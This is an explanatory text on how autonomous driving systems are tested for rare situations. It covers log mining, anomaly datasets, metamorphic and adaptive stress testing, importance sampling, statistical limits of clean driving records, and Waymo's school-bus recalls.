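A situation can be rare because of an object, such as a mattress on a motorway, or because of a condition, such as the heavy smoke that hid a fire scene from a Zoox robotaxi in 2026. It can also be a rare combination of ordinary things. For example, a van may change lanes at the last moment and reveal a stopped car to the driving system behind it. The vehicles and the lane change are familiar, but the system has far less time to brake than usual.

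The difference affects which warnings are likely to work. A mattress may raise an out-of-distribution score because it looks unlike the training images, and a monitor might detect that smoke has degraded the sensor data. In the van example, perception may label every object correctly and with justified confidence. The difficulty is predicting the lane change and leaving enough room for it, so a monitor that checks only the images is unlikely to raise an alarm.

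There are also too many combinations to test one by one. If a tester describes a scene with 20 factors, such as the weather or the speed of the car ahead, and gives each factor five settings, there are 4,750 possible pairs of settings, 142,500 sets of three, and about 95 trillion complete scenes.

### Searching recorded driving

A large fleet encounters many unusual situations, but they make up a tiny part of its recordings. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *WOD-E2E* how Waymo searched its driving logs for such situations to build a public dataset. They used automatic labels for objects and their movements to look for events such as cyclists losing control, animals on the road and cars cutting in aggressively. They also used Gemini, Google's multimodal model, to search for particular unusual objects.

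In a trial on 6.39 million miles of driving, the automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly three miles in every 10,000 driven. A busy fleet would encounter such situations every day, so the dataset is a better test of moderately rare events than of events that occur once in a million miles.

The search also depends on the labels. If Waymo's software missed an object, a rule about objects could not select the scene, although Gemini might still find the scene. Searching for moments of high uncertainty similarly misses scenes in which the system was wrong but confident.

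Disagreement between sensors can reveal some of these confident errors. In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) used such disagreement to find unusual objects in one million road scenes. They removed the ground from each lidar scan, grouped the remaining points into objects and projected these onto the camera image. They then discarded buildings, vegetation and other background, along with anything that a camera detector had recognised as a common object. The remaining objects were mostly solid ones near the road that the detector had not identified. This cut the number of scenes that people had to check by nearly 90%, and about one scene in 1,000 ended up in the dataset.

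The method works well for missed objects but poorly for mislabelled ones. If the camera detector confidently labels a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, the search treats the object as recognised and discards it. Developers could find some of these errors by comparing the label with those in later frames from the same drive. If the label changes from "cyclist" to "pedestrian" once the car is close and has a clear view, the earlier label was probably wrong, even if its confidence score was high.

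### Datasets of unusual objects and events

Researchers have published several collections of unusual scenes. These collections test different things, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on another.

| Dataset | Contents | Task |
|---|---|---|
| CODA | 1,500 road scenes with about 5,900 unusual objects in 34 classes | Draw a box around each object |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Internet images of objects such as elephants, pianos and tents | Mark every pixel that belongs to an unknown object |
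| RoadObstacle21 | Images of objects on roads in Germany and Switzerland | Mark anything on the road ahead, known or unknown |
| WOD-E2E | 4,021 Waymo clips in 11 categories | Choose a path for the next five seconds |

Li and colleagues tested detectors trained on large driving datasets. The best had a mean average recall of 12.8%, which is the share of objects found, averaged over stricter and looser rules for how closely the detector's box must fit the object. Even a detector designed to report unknown objects did not find them reliably. However, more than 90% of the objects belonged to classes that the ordinary detectors had never learned to report, so a low score was almost inevitable. Most of the objects were traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment rather than animals. The detectors also date from 2022 or earlier, so the figure reflects a gap in training at that time, not what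 current cars can detect.

The benchmark *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) measures more directly whether a network can flag something unfamiliar. In its RoadAnomaly21 dataset, the unknown object may be anywhere in the image, even in the sky, where it would hardly affect the car's planning. Its RoadObstacle21 dataset counts only objects on the road. According to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), the RoadObstacle21 images show seven types of road, all in daylight and clear weather. A network could therefore do well on this test and still miss the same objects at night.

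The Waymo dataset tests how well a system chooses a path. For each clip, human raters score three possible paths from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and deduct two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for needless braking or inefficient driving. The system receives the score of the rated path that its path most closely matches, and the score falls as the two diverge. Xu and colleagues designed this measure because the usual one, distance from the path the car actually took, penalises safe alternatives.

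The lowest possible score is 4, even for a system that turns right when every rated path turns left. A system that scored 10 in two thirds of the clips and 4 in the rest would average 8.0. The best system Xu and colleagues discuss averaged 7.99, but that average doesn't show whether it made such errors. The score also doesn't account for any uncertainty the system reports, and because the clips are recordings, a bad path has no consequences in the test.

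### Altering a scene when the right answer is unknown

To check a steering network on a new image, testers normally need to know the correct steering angle. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this by comparing two outputs of the same program. *DeepRoad* (2018) explains the idea with the sine function. A tester who does not know the sine of 0.7 can still check that the program gives the opposite value for −0.7. In general, the test changes an input i with a function f_I and checks that the output p changes as it should:

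p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i))

For a steering network, f_I might add rain to a road image. Rain does not move the road, so the steering angle should stay about the same. If the network steers 2.0 degrees left on the original image, 2.3 degrees left with added fog and 6 degrees right with added snow, the snow image exposes an error, even though nobody has measured the correct angle.

*DeepTest* (2017) introduced this approach for driving networks, using fairly simple image changes. DeepRoad used a generative network to add snow and rain. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a review of such tools, describes the generated scenes as hard to distinguish from the originals.

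A metamorphic test can miss an error that appears in both images. A network that steers towards a mattress in both sunshine and rain passes, because its steering angle stays the same. The relation being tested also has to suit the output, since fog should leave the steering almost unchanged but make the car slow down.

Testers could write a similar relation for uncertainty, for example that reported uncertainty should not fall as fog thickens. A network that became more confident as its view got worse would fail this test even if its steering remained correct.

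### Writing and generating new scenes

A *scenario language* lets testers describe a situation as a short program. They can give a range of values for a detail instead of a single one. For example, a person pushing a bicycle might step off the kerb 20 to 60 metres ahead, at 1 to 2 m/s, at any time between noon and dusk. The simulator draws values from these ranges to produce as many versions as the testers need. Another team can repeat the test from the written description, but the description covers only what somebody thought to include.

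Generative models can simulate objects and events that are difficult to build by hand. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 was trained on a very large collection of videos, so it can produce things that Waymo's cars have never recorded, including a tornado, an elephant and a street full of floating furniture. Waymo trained it further to generate lidar data that matches the camera images.

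Engineers can change the car's actions in the simulation, for example to see what would have happened if it had not yielded. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic signals and the other road users, or ask in words for a different time of day or different weather. The system can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same scene.

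Waymo describes its simulator's output as highly realistic but publishes no measurements to support this. It also doesn't report how many failures the simulator has found. Lidar data for a generated elephant are especially hard to check, because Waymo probably has few real scans of elephants to compare them with.

An uncertainty monitor's alarms are harder to interpret when the scene is generated. If the monitor raises an alarm at a generated image of an elephant in the street, it may be reacting to the unfamiliar animal or to small flaws in the image. Testers can help tell which by generating the same street without the elephant. If the alarm still sounds, the test is weak evidence of how the monitor would respond to a real animal.

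### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* is an automated search for the most likely way a system can fail. Researchers first used it on an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) presents the general method, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at about 25 mph.

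In this search, the *state* is each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. At each step, the search algorithm chooses *disturbances*, which are each pedestrian's acceleration and the error added to the car's measurements of the pedestrians. The car responds according to its driving rules, and the simulator computes the next state. The run ends when the car hits a pedestrian or time runs out.

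The algorithm then receives a *reward*, which in this case is never above zero:

- 0 when a collision occurs
- −10,000 − 1,000 × d if time runs out, where d is the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian
- −log(1 + M) at every other step, where M measures how unusual the disturbance was

For a single disturbance, M is the number of standard deviations from its expected value. A pedestrian who walks on normally does not reduce the reward, and one who accelerates by three standard deviations reduces it by 1.39. The large penalty steers the search towards collisions, and the distance term gives a near miss a higher reward than a wide one, so the algorithm can improve gradually. Among the collisions, the one that needs the least unusual behaviour earns the highest total reward.

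After many runs, the algorithm learns which disturbances earn the most reward. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) formally defines the goal as finding the most probable sequence of events that ends in one of a chosen set of failures. E. Koren and colleagues compared two algorithms, a tree search and a neural network trained by trial and error.

| Starting position | Best reward | Steps, tree search | Steps, neural network | At fault |
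|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | −62 | 491 million | 0.8 million | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | −1.7 | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | Car |
| Two pedestrians, one on each side | −52 | 1.61 billion | 1 million | Pedestrian |

The collision with a reward of −1.7 is the most useful of the three. The pedestrian walked almost exactly as expected, and the car hit them because its rules ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road. A developer can correct that by making the car respond to people on the kerb. In the other two, a pedestrian had to turn towards the car to cause the collision.

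Koren and colleagues report that the neural network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as the tree search, which is true of two of the cases, but the figure was 43% in the one where the car was at fault. They also multiplied the tree search's step counts by 100 to allow for repeated runs. A single tree search found the at-fault collision in about 18,500 steps on average, compared with the network's 800,000, so the simpler algorithm was quicker at finding the easiest failure.

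The result is also "most likely" only according to the reward. Under the formula above, one disturbance of nine standard deviations receives a penalty of 2.3, while four disturbances of one standard deviation receive a total penalty of 2.8. The search would therefore choose the single extreme event, although it is far less probable under a normal distribution than the four small ones. A later version of the method uses M instead of its logarithm, which ranks these two examples correctly. Both versions depend on a model of how pedestrians behave, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was simple.

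### How often would it happen?

A search can find a failure without showing how often it would occur. The obvious way to estimate that is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes. If a crash has a probability p in each run, the relative error of the estimate after n runs is about

1 / √(n × p)

For an error of 10%, the simulation must produce about 100 crashes. If the crash happens once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs.

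*Importance sampling* makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. In the earlier example of the van that reveals a stopped car, suppose the van changes lane at the last moment in one run in 1,000, a stopped car is in front of it in one run in 1,000, and the two are independent. If the driving system crashes whenever both happen, it crashes on average once in a million runs.

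A tester can raise each probability to one in ten, so that the crash occurs once in 100 runs. Each event is then 100 times too common, and a crash that needs both is 10,000 times too common, so the tester counts each simulated crash as 1/10,000 of a crash. About 10,000 runs produce 100 crashes, which is again enough to estimate the crash rate with a 10% error. If 10,000 runs produce 103 crashes, the estimate is 103 / 10,000 / 10,000, or 1.03 in a million.

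The saving is this large only if the crashes have similar weights. Suppose 99 of the 100 crashes have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 100, because it arose from behaviour that the tester had made only slightly more common. That one crash supplies about half of the total. The 100 crashes then give only as much precision as (Σw)² / Σw² equally weighted crashes, which here is 199² / 10,099, or about 4. The relative error is therefore about 50% instead of 10%.

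A worse problem arises when the altered simulation never produces a certain type of crash. If half of all real crashes happen in a way the tester did not include, the estimated crash rate will be half the true rate. The calculated error will still be about 10%, because the formula uses only the crashes that appeared.

The landmark study on speeding up such tests, by Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in 2023. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes how the researchers drove real automated cars on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. A neural network controlled the virtual vehicles and had learned when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. The researchers trained it only on safety-critical moments, because it would have learned very little from long stretches of uneventful driving.

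According to the university's account, the method reduces the required test miles by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, although the factor in its headline is 1,000. Either reduction would be large, since the alternative is hundreds of millions of miles or more. The virtual vehicles tested how the cars responded to dangerous traffic, but this kind of approach does not test whether a camera would have detected those vehicles.

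### Recent searches on complete systems

Newer methods save time by starting from drives that almost went wrong. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) introduced Foresee, which searches a crash-free simulated drive for moments when another road user came close to the car or crossed its path. Foresee then reruns a short clip around each of the riskiest moments with the nearest road user changed slightly. For example, it may replace a slow vehicle with a faster one that reaches the junction at the same time as the car.

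Naziri and Stocco ran 34,416 simulations in CARLA, which produced more than 600 failures. Foresee found 2.3 times as many failures as a method that chose moments at random, and 38% more than one that chose them using SelfOracle, the monitor that flags unusual images. This fits the earlier point that combinations can be dangerous without looking unusual.

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) searched for errors in the planner of Baidu's Apollo. They analysed its code and found 80 possible changes between driving modes, such as from following a lane to turning at traffic lights. They combined these with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles, then repeatedly altered the most dangerous combinations. A run counted as a failure if the car crashed, stopped moving or did not complete its route.

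Of 20,635 tests, 520 (2.5%) revealed hazardous behaviour. Kim and colleagues traced these failures to 15 root causes, an average of about 35 failures for each, so the number of failures a search reports is a poor measure of how many defects it has found. When they corrected four of the causes, the failures from those causes disappeared without obvious side effects. More defects could remain in the planner's code, because the tests exercised only 63% of the possible outcomes of its decisions. This was partly because the simulator's maps did not support every change of driving mode.

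Other researchers control how hostile the traffic is. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, trained a vehicle to interfere with the car under test. Its reward contains

sin(α) × interference + cos(α) × efficient driving

along with terms for collisions and for breaking driving norms. At α = 0 the vehicle only tries to drive efficiently, and at 90 degrees its reward comes from interference. Testers can raise α until the car fails and compare that point between two versions of the software. But α is a setting and not a probability, so it doesn't show how often a car would meet such a driver.

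### Did the system show any doubt?

Foresee and SafePlanner do not include uncertainty in their definitions of failure. To find false confidence, testers also need to record when the system's uncertainty rose, the last moment when braking would have prevented a crash, and what the car did.

| Uncertainty before the crash | The car's response | What probably needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed low | Kept its speed | The uncertainty estimate, because this is false confidence |
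| Rose too late | Braked but could not stop | The speed of the warning |
| Rose in time | Kept its speed | The planner, which ignored the warning |
| Rose in time | Slowed or handed over | The fallback, unless no response could have worked |

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* relates detectors' confidence to a car's stopping distance. For the paper, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran five detectors on images of a stop sign and averaged their confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. Disagreement between detectors lowers the average. If three give 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 and two miss the sign, it is only 0.52. The system passes if the average exceeds a chosen threshold while the car still has room to stop.

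At 30 mph with a one-second reaction time, a car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. If fog delays a confident detection until the sign is 40 metres away, the car can stop in time on the dry road but not on the wet one, even though its perception is the same in both cases. In the experiments, low light from fog or a low sun had the largest effect on the detectors. The detectors were trained on everyday photographs, so the results are weak evidence about detectors designed for driving.

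This test measures whether the system becomes correctly confident in time. It does not catch a system that is confidently wrong, such as one that reports a clear road beyond a mattress. Testers could search for those cases directly with adaptive stress testing by limiting the set of failures, E, to collisions in which the system's uncertainty stayed low until it was too late to brake. The search would then return the most likely crash of that kind instead of the most likely crash of any kind.

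As in fault injection, they would also need runs that end safely, to check whether uncertainty rises just as much in harmless fog.

Once a person takes over from the driving software, testers can't see what would have happened otherwise, so handovers need a separate check. *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test site that combines real cars with virtual traffic. When a person takes over, the platform keeps running the driving software in parallel to see whether it could have handled the situation. This could reveal false alarms, where the software asked for help but would have coped, and false confidence, where a person took over without being asked and the software would have crashed.

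### Crashes nobody could avoid and scenes that never occur

Critics of automated search object that it is easy to make a car crash if the other road users try hard enough. The early results support this objection. Koren and colleagues tested three cases. The pedestrian was to blame in two of them, and the researchers conceded that these collisions gave a designer no useful information.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, filtered out such crashes with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for deciding who caused a collision. For a car following another at speed v₁, the rules require a distance of at least

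d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + ρa)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

Here v₂ is the speed of the vehicle in front, ρ the response time of the car behind, a its greatest acceleration during that time, b the braking required of it, and B the hardest braking possible for the vehicle in front. Once the situation becomes dangerous, the car must respond in a way the rules allow. A collision counts in the search only if the car failed to respond this way for more than a chosen share of the run.

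Most of the collisions found without the filter were not the car's fault. With the filter, the car had behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. The original search also kept returning the same collision, in which a pedestrian walked into a car that had stopped well before the crossing, so Corso and colleagues added a bonus for collisions that differed from those already found.

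The filter's result depends on its settings. If both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, a is 1 m/s², b is 5 m/s² and B is 7 m/s², the safe distance is 23.6 metres with a response time of half a second and 11.4 metres with no delay. A car 15 metres behind would be too close with the half-second delay but blameless without it. Corso and colleagues used no delay because their simulated car had none, but a real car needs time to detect a hazard.

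Under the rules, fault also depends only on what the system does once a collision is imminent. A careful driver slows down before passing a parked van that might hide a child. A system that keeps its speed and then brakes perfectly when the child appears is not at fault under the rules, so the filter could discard a crash that a careful driver would have avoided.

Comparing two systems is a more direct way to tell whether a crash was avoidable. Lee describes a version of adaptive stress testing that searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another. If an older version of the software avoids the crash in the same scene, the crash was avoidable. It may still have been avoidable when both versions crash, since they may share a defect.

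The search may also return scenes that never occur on a road. Adaptive stress testing reduces this risk by penalising unusual behaviour, and Guo, Xu and colleagues penalise vehicles that leave their lane or move abruptly. Foresee starts from a complete simulated drive and checks that its changes are physically possible. But one of those changes sets the other vehicle's steering to a random value from the full range the simulator accepts, so it can still produce a sudden swerve that few drivers would make.

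Filtering too strictly can also remove realistic scenes, because real drivers sometimes do things that look implausible. In one of Waymo's published simulations, its car avoids a vehicle travelling in the wrong direction. The simulation begins with a recording of a real event, but a filter that required other vehicles to obey the rules of the road would remove it.

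## Do failures found in testing predict failures on the road?

Failures found in testing only partly predict failures on the road. Tests find real weaknesses, but results from recorded data poorly predict which ones will make a real car fail. Passed tests and miles driven without a failure also rule out less than they seem to, and fixing each failure after it appears may not make a system safe if new kinds keep appearing.

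### The same disturbances in three kinds of test

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) applied 72 disturbances to recorded data, then to a car's computers and finally to a full-size car on a public street. The disturbances were 41 changes to camera images, such as glare, blur and pixelation, and 31 to lidar data, such as snow, missing beams and random noise. The car, a Volkswagen Passat, could run two driving systems. One was an end-to-end camera network similar to DAVE-2, the steering network used in the earlier tests of ensembles and dropout. The other, Autoware Mini, groups lidar points into objects and plans a path around them.

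The researchers first applied each disturbance to a 128-second recording of normal driving. They measured the average squared change in the camera network's steering angle and the share of the lidar system's original detections that remained. They then replayed recorded data on the car's hardware to check whether each disturbance could run fast enough for live use. Finally, they altered the live sensor data while the car drove at 20 km/h along a street with curves, parked cars and no lane markings. They began with the highest severity and tried milder versions if the car failed.

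The hardware stage measured computing time and excluded some of the most realistic disturbances. Two detailed snow models took about 22 and 36 seconds to alter one lidar scan, well over the limit of 0.2 seconds. The road tests therefore used a simplified snow model that took less than 4 milliseconds.

The table shows some of the cases in which the recorded data and the street agreed or disagreed.

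| Sensor | Disturbance | Average result on recorded data | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Snowflakes | Steering error 2.66 | Unstable from the start at all but the mildest severity |
| Camera | Raindrops | Steering error 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Camera | Glass-like blur | Steering error 0.23 | Oversteered at the three highest severities |
| Camera | High-pass filter | Steering error 0.10 | Collision at the highest severity |
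| Lidar | Random thinning | 74% of detections remained | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Lidar | Fewer beams | 75% of detections remained | Collision at two of three severities |
| Lidar | Impulse noise | 96% of detections remained | Failed at all three severities |

For the camera network, the rank correlation between steering error on recorded data and failure on the street was 0.56. A value of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40. A developer who used recorded data to decide what to fix first would do better than chance but miss some of the worst problems.

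Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that none of the five worst camera cases on recorded data were among the five worst on the street. This is weaker evidence against testing on recorded data than it seems, because each combination of disturbance and severity seems to have had only one run on the street. Each run either failed or did not, and far more than five failed, so the choice of the worst five is partly arbitrary.

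Chance probably explains some of the other disagreements too. When the researchers later tested the camera network in three drives on a wet road, the car left the road once, collided once and completed the route once. But chance is a poor explanation for the disagreement over impulse noise, which barely affected the lidar detections on recorded data but made the car fail every time.

### How a small error grows

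On recorded data, a steering error doesn't affect the next image, which still shows the road from the car's original path. On the street, the error moves the car, so the next image shows the road from a slightly wrong position. The network then has to correct the mistake while the disturbance continues.

Suppose a disturbance pushes the car 0.1 metres sideways each second, and the network removes half of any sideways error each second. The error settles at 0.2 metres, where the correction equals the push. If the disturbance also weakens the network's corrections to 5% of the error each second, the error settles at 2 metres, which is enough to hit a parked car. Testing the network on a recording of a well-centred car might give similar results in both cases, because the recording contains few large errors to correct.

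Averages also hide brief errors. One change in colour balance produced an average squared error of at most 0.03, yet at one moment it changed the steering by about a sixth of a turn of the wheel. The car still completed the route, but the same jolt could be more serious in a curve. Most camera failures clustered in a few places, including the turns in the middle of the route, but an average over a recording gives every metre of road the same weight.

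In the lidar runs that succeeded, the system still detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 metres on average. However, it failed to detect some vehicles for a few frames at a time. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that these gaps kept the planner from settling on a path. The explanation fits the earlier planner tests, in which a short gap in detection caused a crash only if it came at the wrong moment.

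The study covers one car, one street and two fairly simple systems, and the camera network had learned to drive on that same street. It is good evidence that recorded data can mislead, but weaker evidence of how badly such data would mislead a company with a modern system and millions of recordings. The published results also don't show whether either system's uncertainty rose before the system failed.

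### What simulation adds and leaves out

Haq, Shin and colleagues had already found a similar gap in 2020, when they tested the same steering networks on recorded data and in a simulator. Large errors on recorded data always led to serious violations in the simulator, but the simulator tests also exposed many violations that the tests on recorded data had not. The Passat results support the second finding but not the first. Raindrops caused a larger steering error than several disturbances that made the car fail, yet the car completed the route with them.

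A closed-loop simulator lets errors accumulate as they do on the street, but it simplifies the sensors and the car. The simulated camera may lack the flare and noise of a real one, and the simulated steering may respond without the usual delay. Laboratory results can also be too pessimistic. For example, altered traffic signs that had fooled research models mostly did not work on production cars.

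Even a realistic simulator can't test every situation, so developers have to assume that a result also applies to similar situations. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, question two of these assumptions. The first is that a system which passes a hard test will pass easier versions of it. A car that stops for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead may fail when the pedestrian is 40 metres ahead, because with the extra distance it may choose a different manoeuvre and get it wrong. The second is that a system which completes a manoeuvre could also complete it if it started from any point along the way.

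Most of the eight openly available driving systems that Li and colleagues tested did not meet these two conditions. When such a system passes a test at the limit of what is possible, testers can infer little about how it will handle ordinary driving, so they have to check easier cases as well.

Li and colleagues also warn against tests that a car can pass without changing its behaviour. If a car can reach a green light in time at its current speed, crossing the junction doesn't show whether it responded to the light or ignored it.

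### What a clean record proves

Driving on public roads avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but serious crashes are so rare that a clean record proves little until it is very long. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of none in N miles is

exp(−λN)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting exp(−λN) equal to 0.05 gives

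λ = −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N

If a system drives N miles with zero events, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N per mile. After a million miles without a death, the true rate could still be as high as three deaths per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. The US then had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 mph. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which a fleet as safe as human drivers would reach after 8.8 billion miles.

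Large fleets can now reach the first target of 275 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week (NHTSA, 2025). At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes a little over two and a half years.

However, the rule assumes a constant rate, and companies keep changing their software. If a company replaces a version after 11 weeks at two million miles a week, that version has driven at most 22 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate is about 14 per 100 million miles, or 12.5 times the human rate. Miles from earlier versions count only if the new version is at least as safe, which is what the company is trying to show.

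The miles also have to resemble future driving. A clean record on dry streets is weak evidence of safety in snow. Importance sampling can reduce the distance required, but only for kinds of failure that the simulator can produce.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Crashes that injure someone are much more common than fatal ones, so they allow an earlier comparison with human drivers. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer with injuries to pedestrians. The figures are Waymo's own, but NPR adds that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support its claim to be safer.

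Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious-injury crashes. This newer figure is less certain because Head Topics is a news aggregator and misreports another incident in the same article.

A reduction of this size would be a large benefit even if the true figure were somewhat lower. But it is an average, so a rare confident error barely changes it. Suppose a driverless fleet has nine serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100. If a new defect causes one more, the reduction falls from 91% to 90%. A count of nine typically varies by about three by chance, so nobody could detect the defect from the average.

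Crash counts also omit errors that happen to do no harm, such as passing a stopped school bus when no child is in the way. The crash rate therefore can't measure how well a system recognises its own uncertainty.

### Does fixing each failure make the system safe?

When developers find a failure, they usually correct it and test again. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this may not be enough if surprises are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that much of the total risk comes from a very large number of extremely rare situations. Correcting the failures that have already occurred would then remove little of the risk, because the next surprise will probably be a new one.

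Suppose each kind of surprise i occurs λᵢ times per mile, and developers perfectly correct every kind as soon as it appears. A kind remains uncorrected after N miles with probability exp(−λᵢN), so the expected rate of surprises that remain is

Σᵢ λᵢ × exp(−λᵢN)

The table compares two invented fleets that both start with ten surprises per million miles.

| | Ten kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
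|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 1 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Rate at the start, per million miles | 10 | 10 |
| Rate after 5 million miles | 0.07 | 9.995 |
| Rate after 1 billion miles | Almost 0 | 9.05 |

After five million miles, the first fleet has probably met all ten of its kinds of surprise, and corrections have nearly eliminated them. The second fleet has had about 50 surprises, each of a different kind, and correcting them has barely changed the rate of new ones. Even after a billion miles and thousands of perfect corrections, that rate would have fallen by less than 10%.

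The opposing view is that a large fleet can shrink the tail, because it encounters rare events sooner and a company can send each correction to every car. A fleet that drives two million miles a week will encounter a situation that occurs once in ten million miles about every five weeks. More importantly, a trained network may learn something from one situation that helps in others. The calculation above assumes that each correction fixes only one kind of surprise, so it would be too pessimistic if one round of training fixed thousands.

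The Passat experiment offers some support for this. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the camera network with an altered copy of each training image, then tested it in real sun glare, on a wet road, and with mud or raindrops on the windscreen. The original network completed one of 12 runs, and the retrained network completed all 12. The artificial disturbances did not closely match the real ones, so the network had learned something more general than the altered images. But the artificial disturbances included glare, raindrops and splatter, so the test shows that training can carry over from artificial to real versions of a problem, and is weaker evidence that it helps with problems nobody thought to imitate.

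Developers could partly settle the question with their own records. Under the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures. If 50 failures include 45 kinds that have each occurred once, the next failure has about a 90% chance of being of a new kind. If the same ten kinds keep recurring, correcting them will help a great deal. The estimate depends on how broadly engineers define a "kind", and companies do not publish enough data for outsiders to calculate it.

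Public recalls show that new kinds of failure still appear after a fleet has driven more than 100 million miles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that its cars might detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down but not stop. NHTSA also lists a recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. These cases fit Koopman's argument but don't prove it, since the fleet was also driving more miles in more places.

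Not every dangerous failure comes from the tail either. Tesla's visibility crashes involved glare and fog, which a large fleet meets every day.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's problem with school buses tests another assumption, that a correction works. US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars sometimes stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early.

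The software included a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and move it to clear the path. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so the millions of miles driven until then did not reveal it.

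This failure may not have involved misjudged uncertainty. Waymo says the car detected and responded to the bus, then gave one rule priority over a more important one. The system may have been confident but wrong in judging that the car was blocking another vehicle, but Waymo has not published how certain the system was. An out-of-distribution monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because a school bus in daylight is a common sight.

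The first known case occurred on 22 September, and Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. The company installed new software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, but that schools in Austin, Texas, had reported five more incidents in November. Some of these cars may still have had the old software, since the last of the 12 citations came three days before the rollout ended.

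Old software can't explain a later violation in Austin. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) describes how Waymo tested its cars around the city's school buses in December, yet Austin's schools reported another violation on 12 January. The schools had counted 24 violations by then.

The January incident had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which suggests that doing better than human drivers is a low standard here.

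In this incident, the system stopped and asked for help, as an uncertain system should, but the fallback failed because the assistant made a mistake. A simulation of the driving software alone would not have included that mistake. Developers would need to test the car, the question it asks the assistant, the video the assistant sees and the time available to answer.

Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the 2025 correction was adequate. According to the agency, most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. The query will also examine what caused them, which may be the original defect or something else, such as wrong answers from remote staff.

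Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but its statement, as Reuters quotes it, does not say how many stopped school buses its cars met. By the 3/N rule, if they had met 1,000 without a violation, the 95% upper bound would still be three violations per 1,000 buses. The period also included the summer holidays, and police do not cite every violation.

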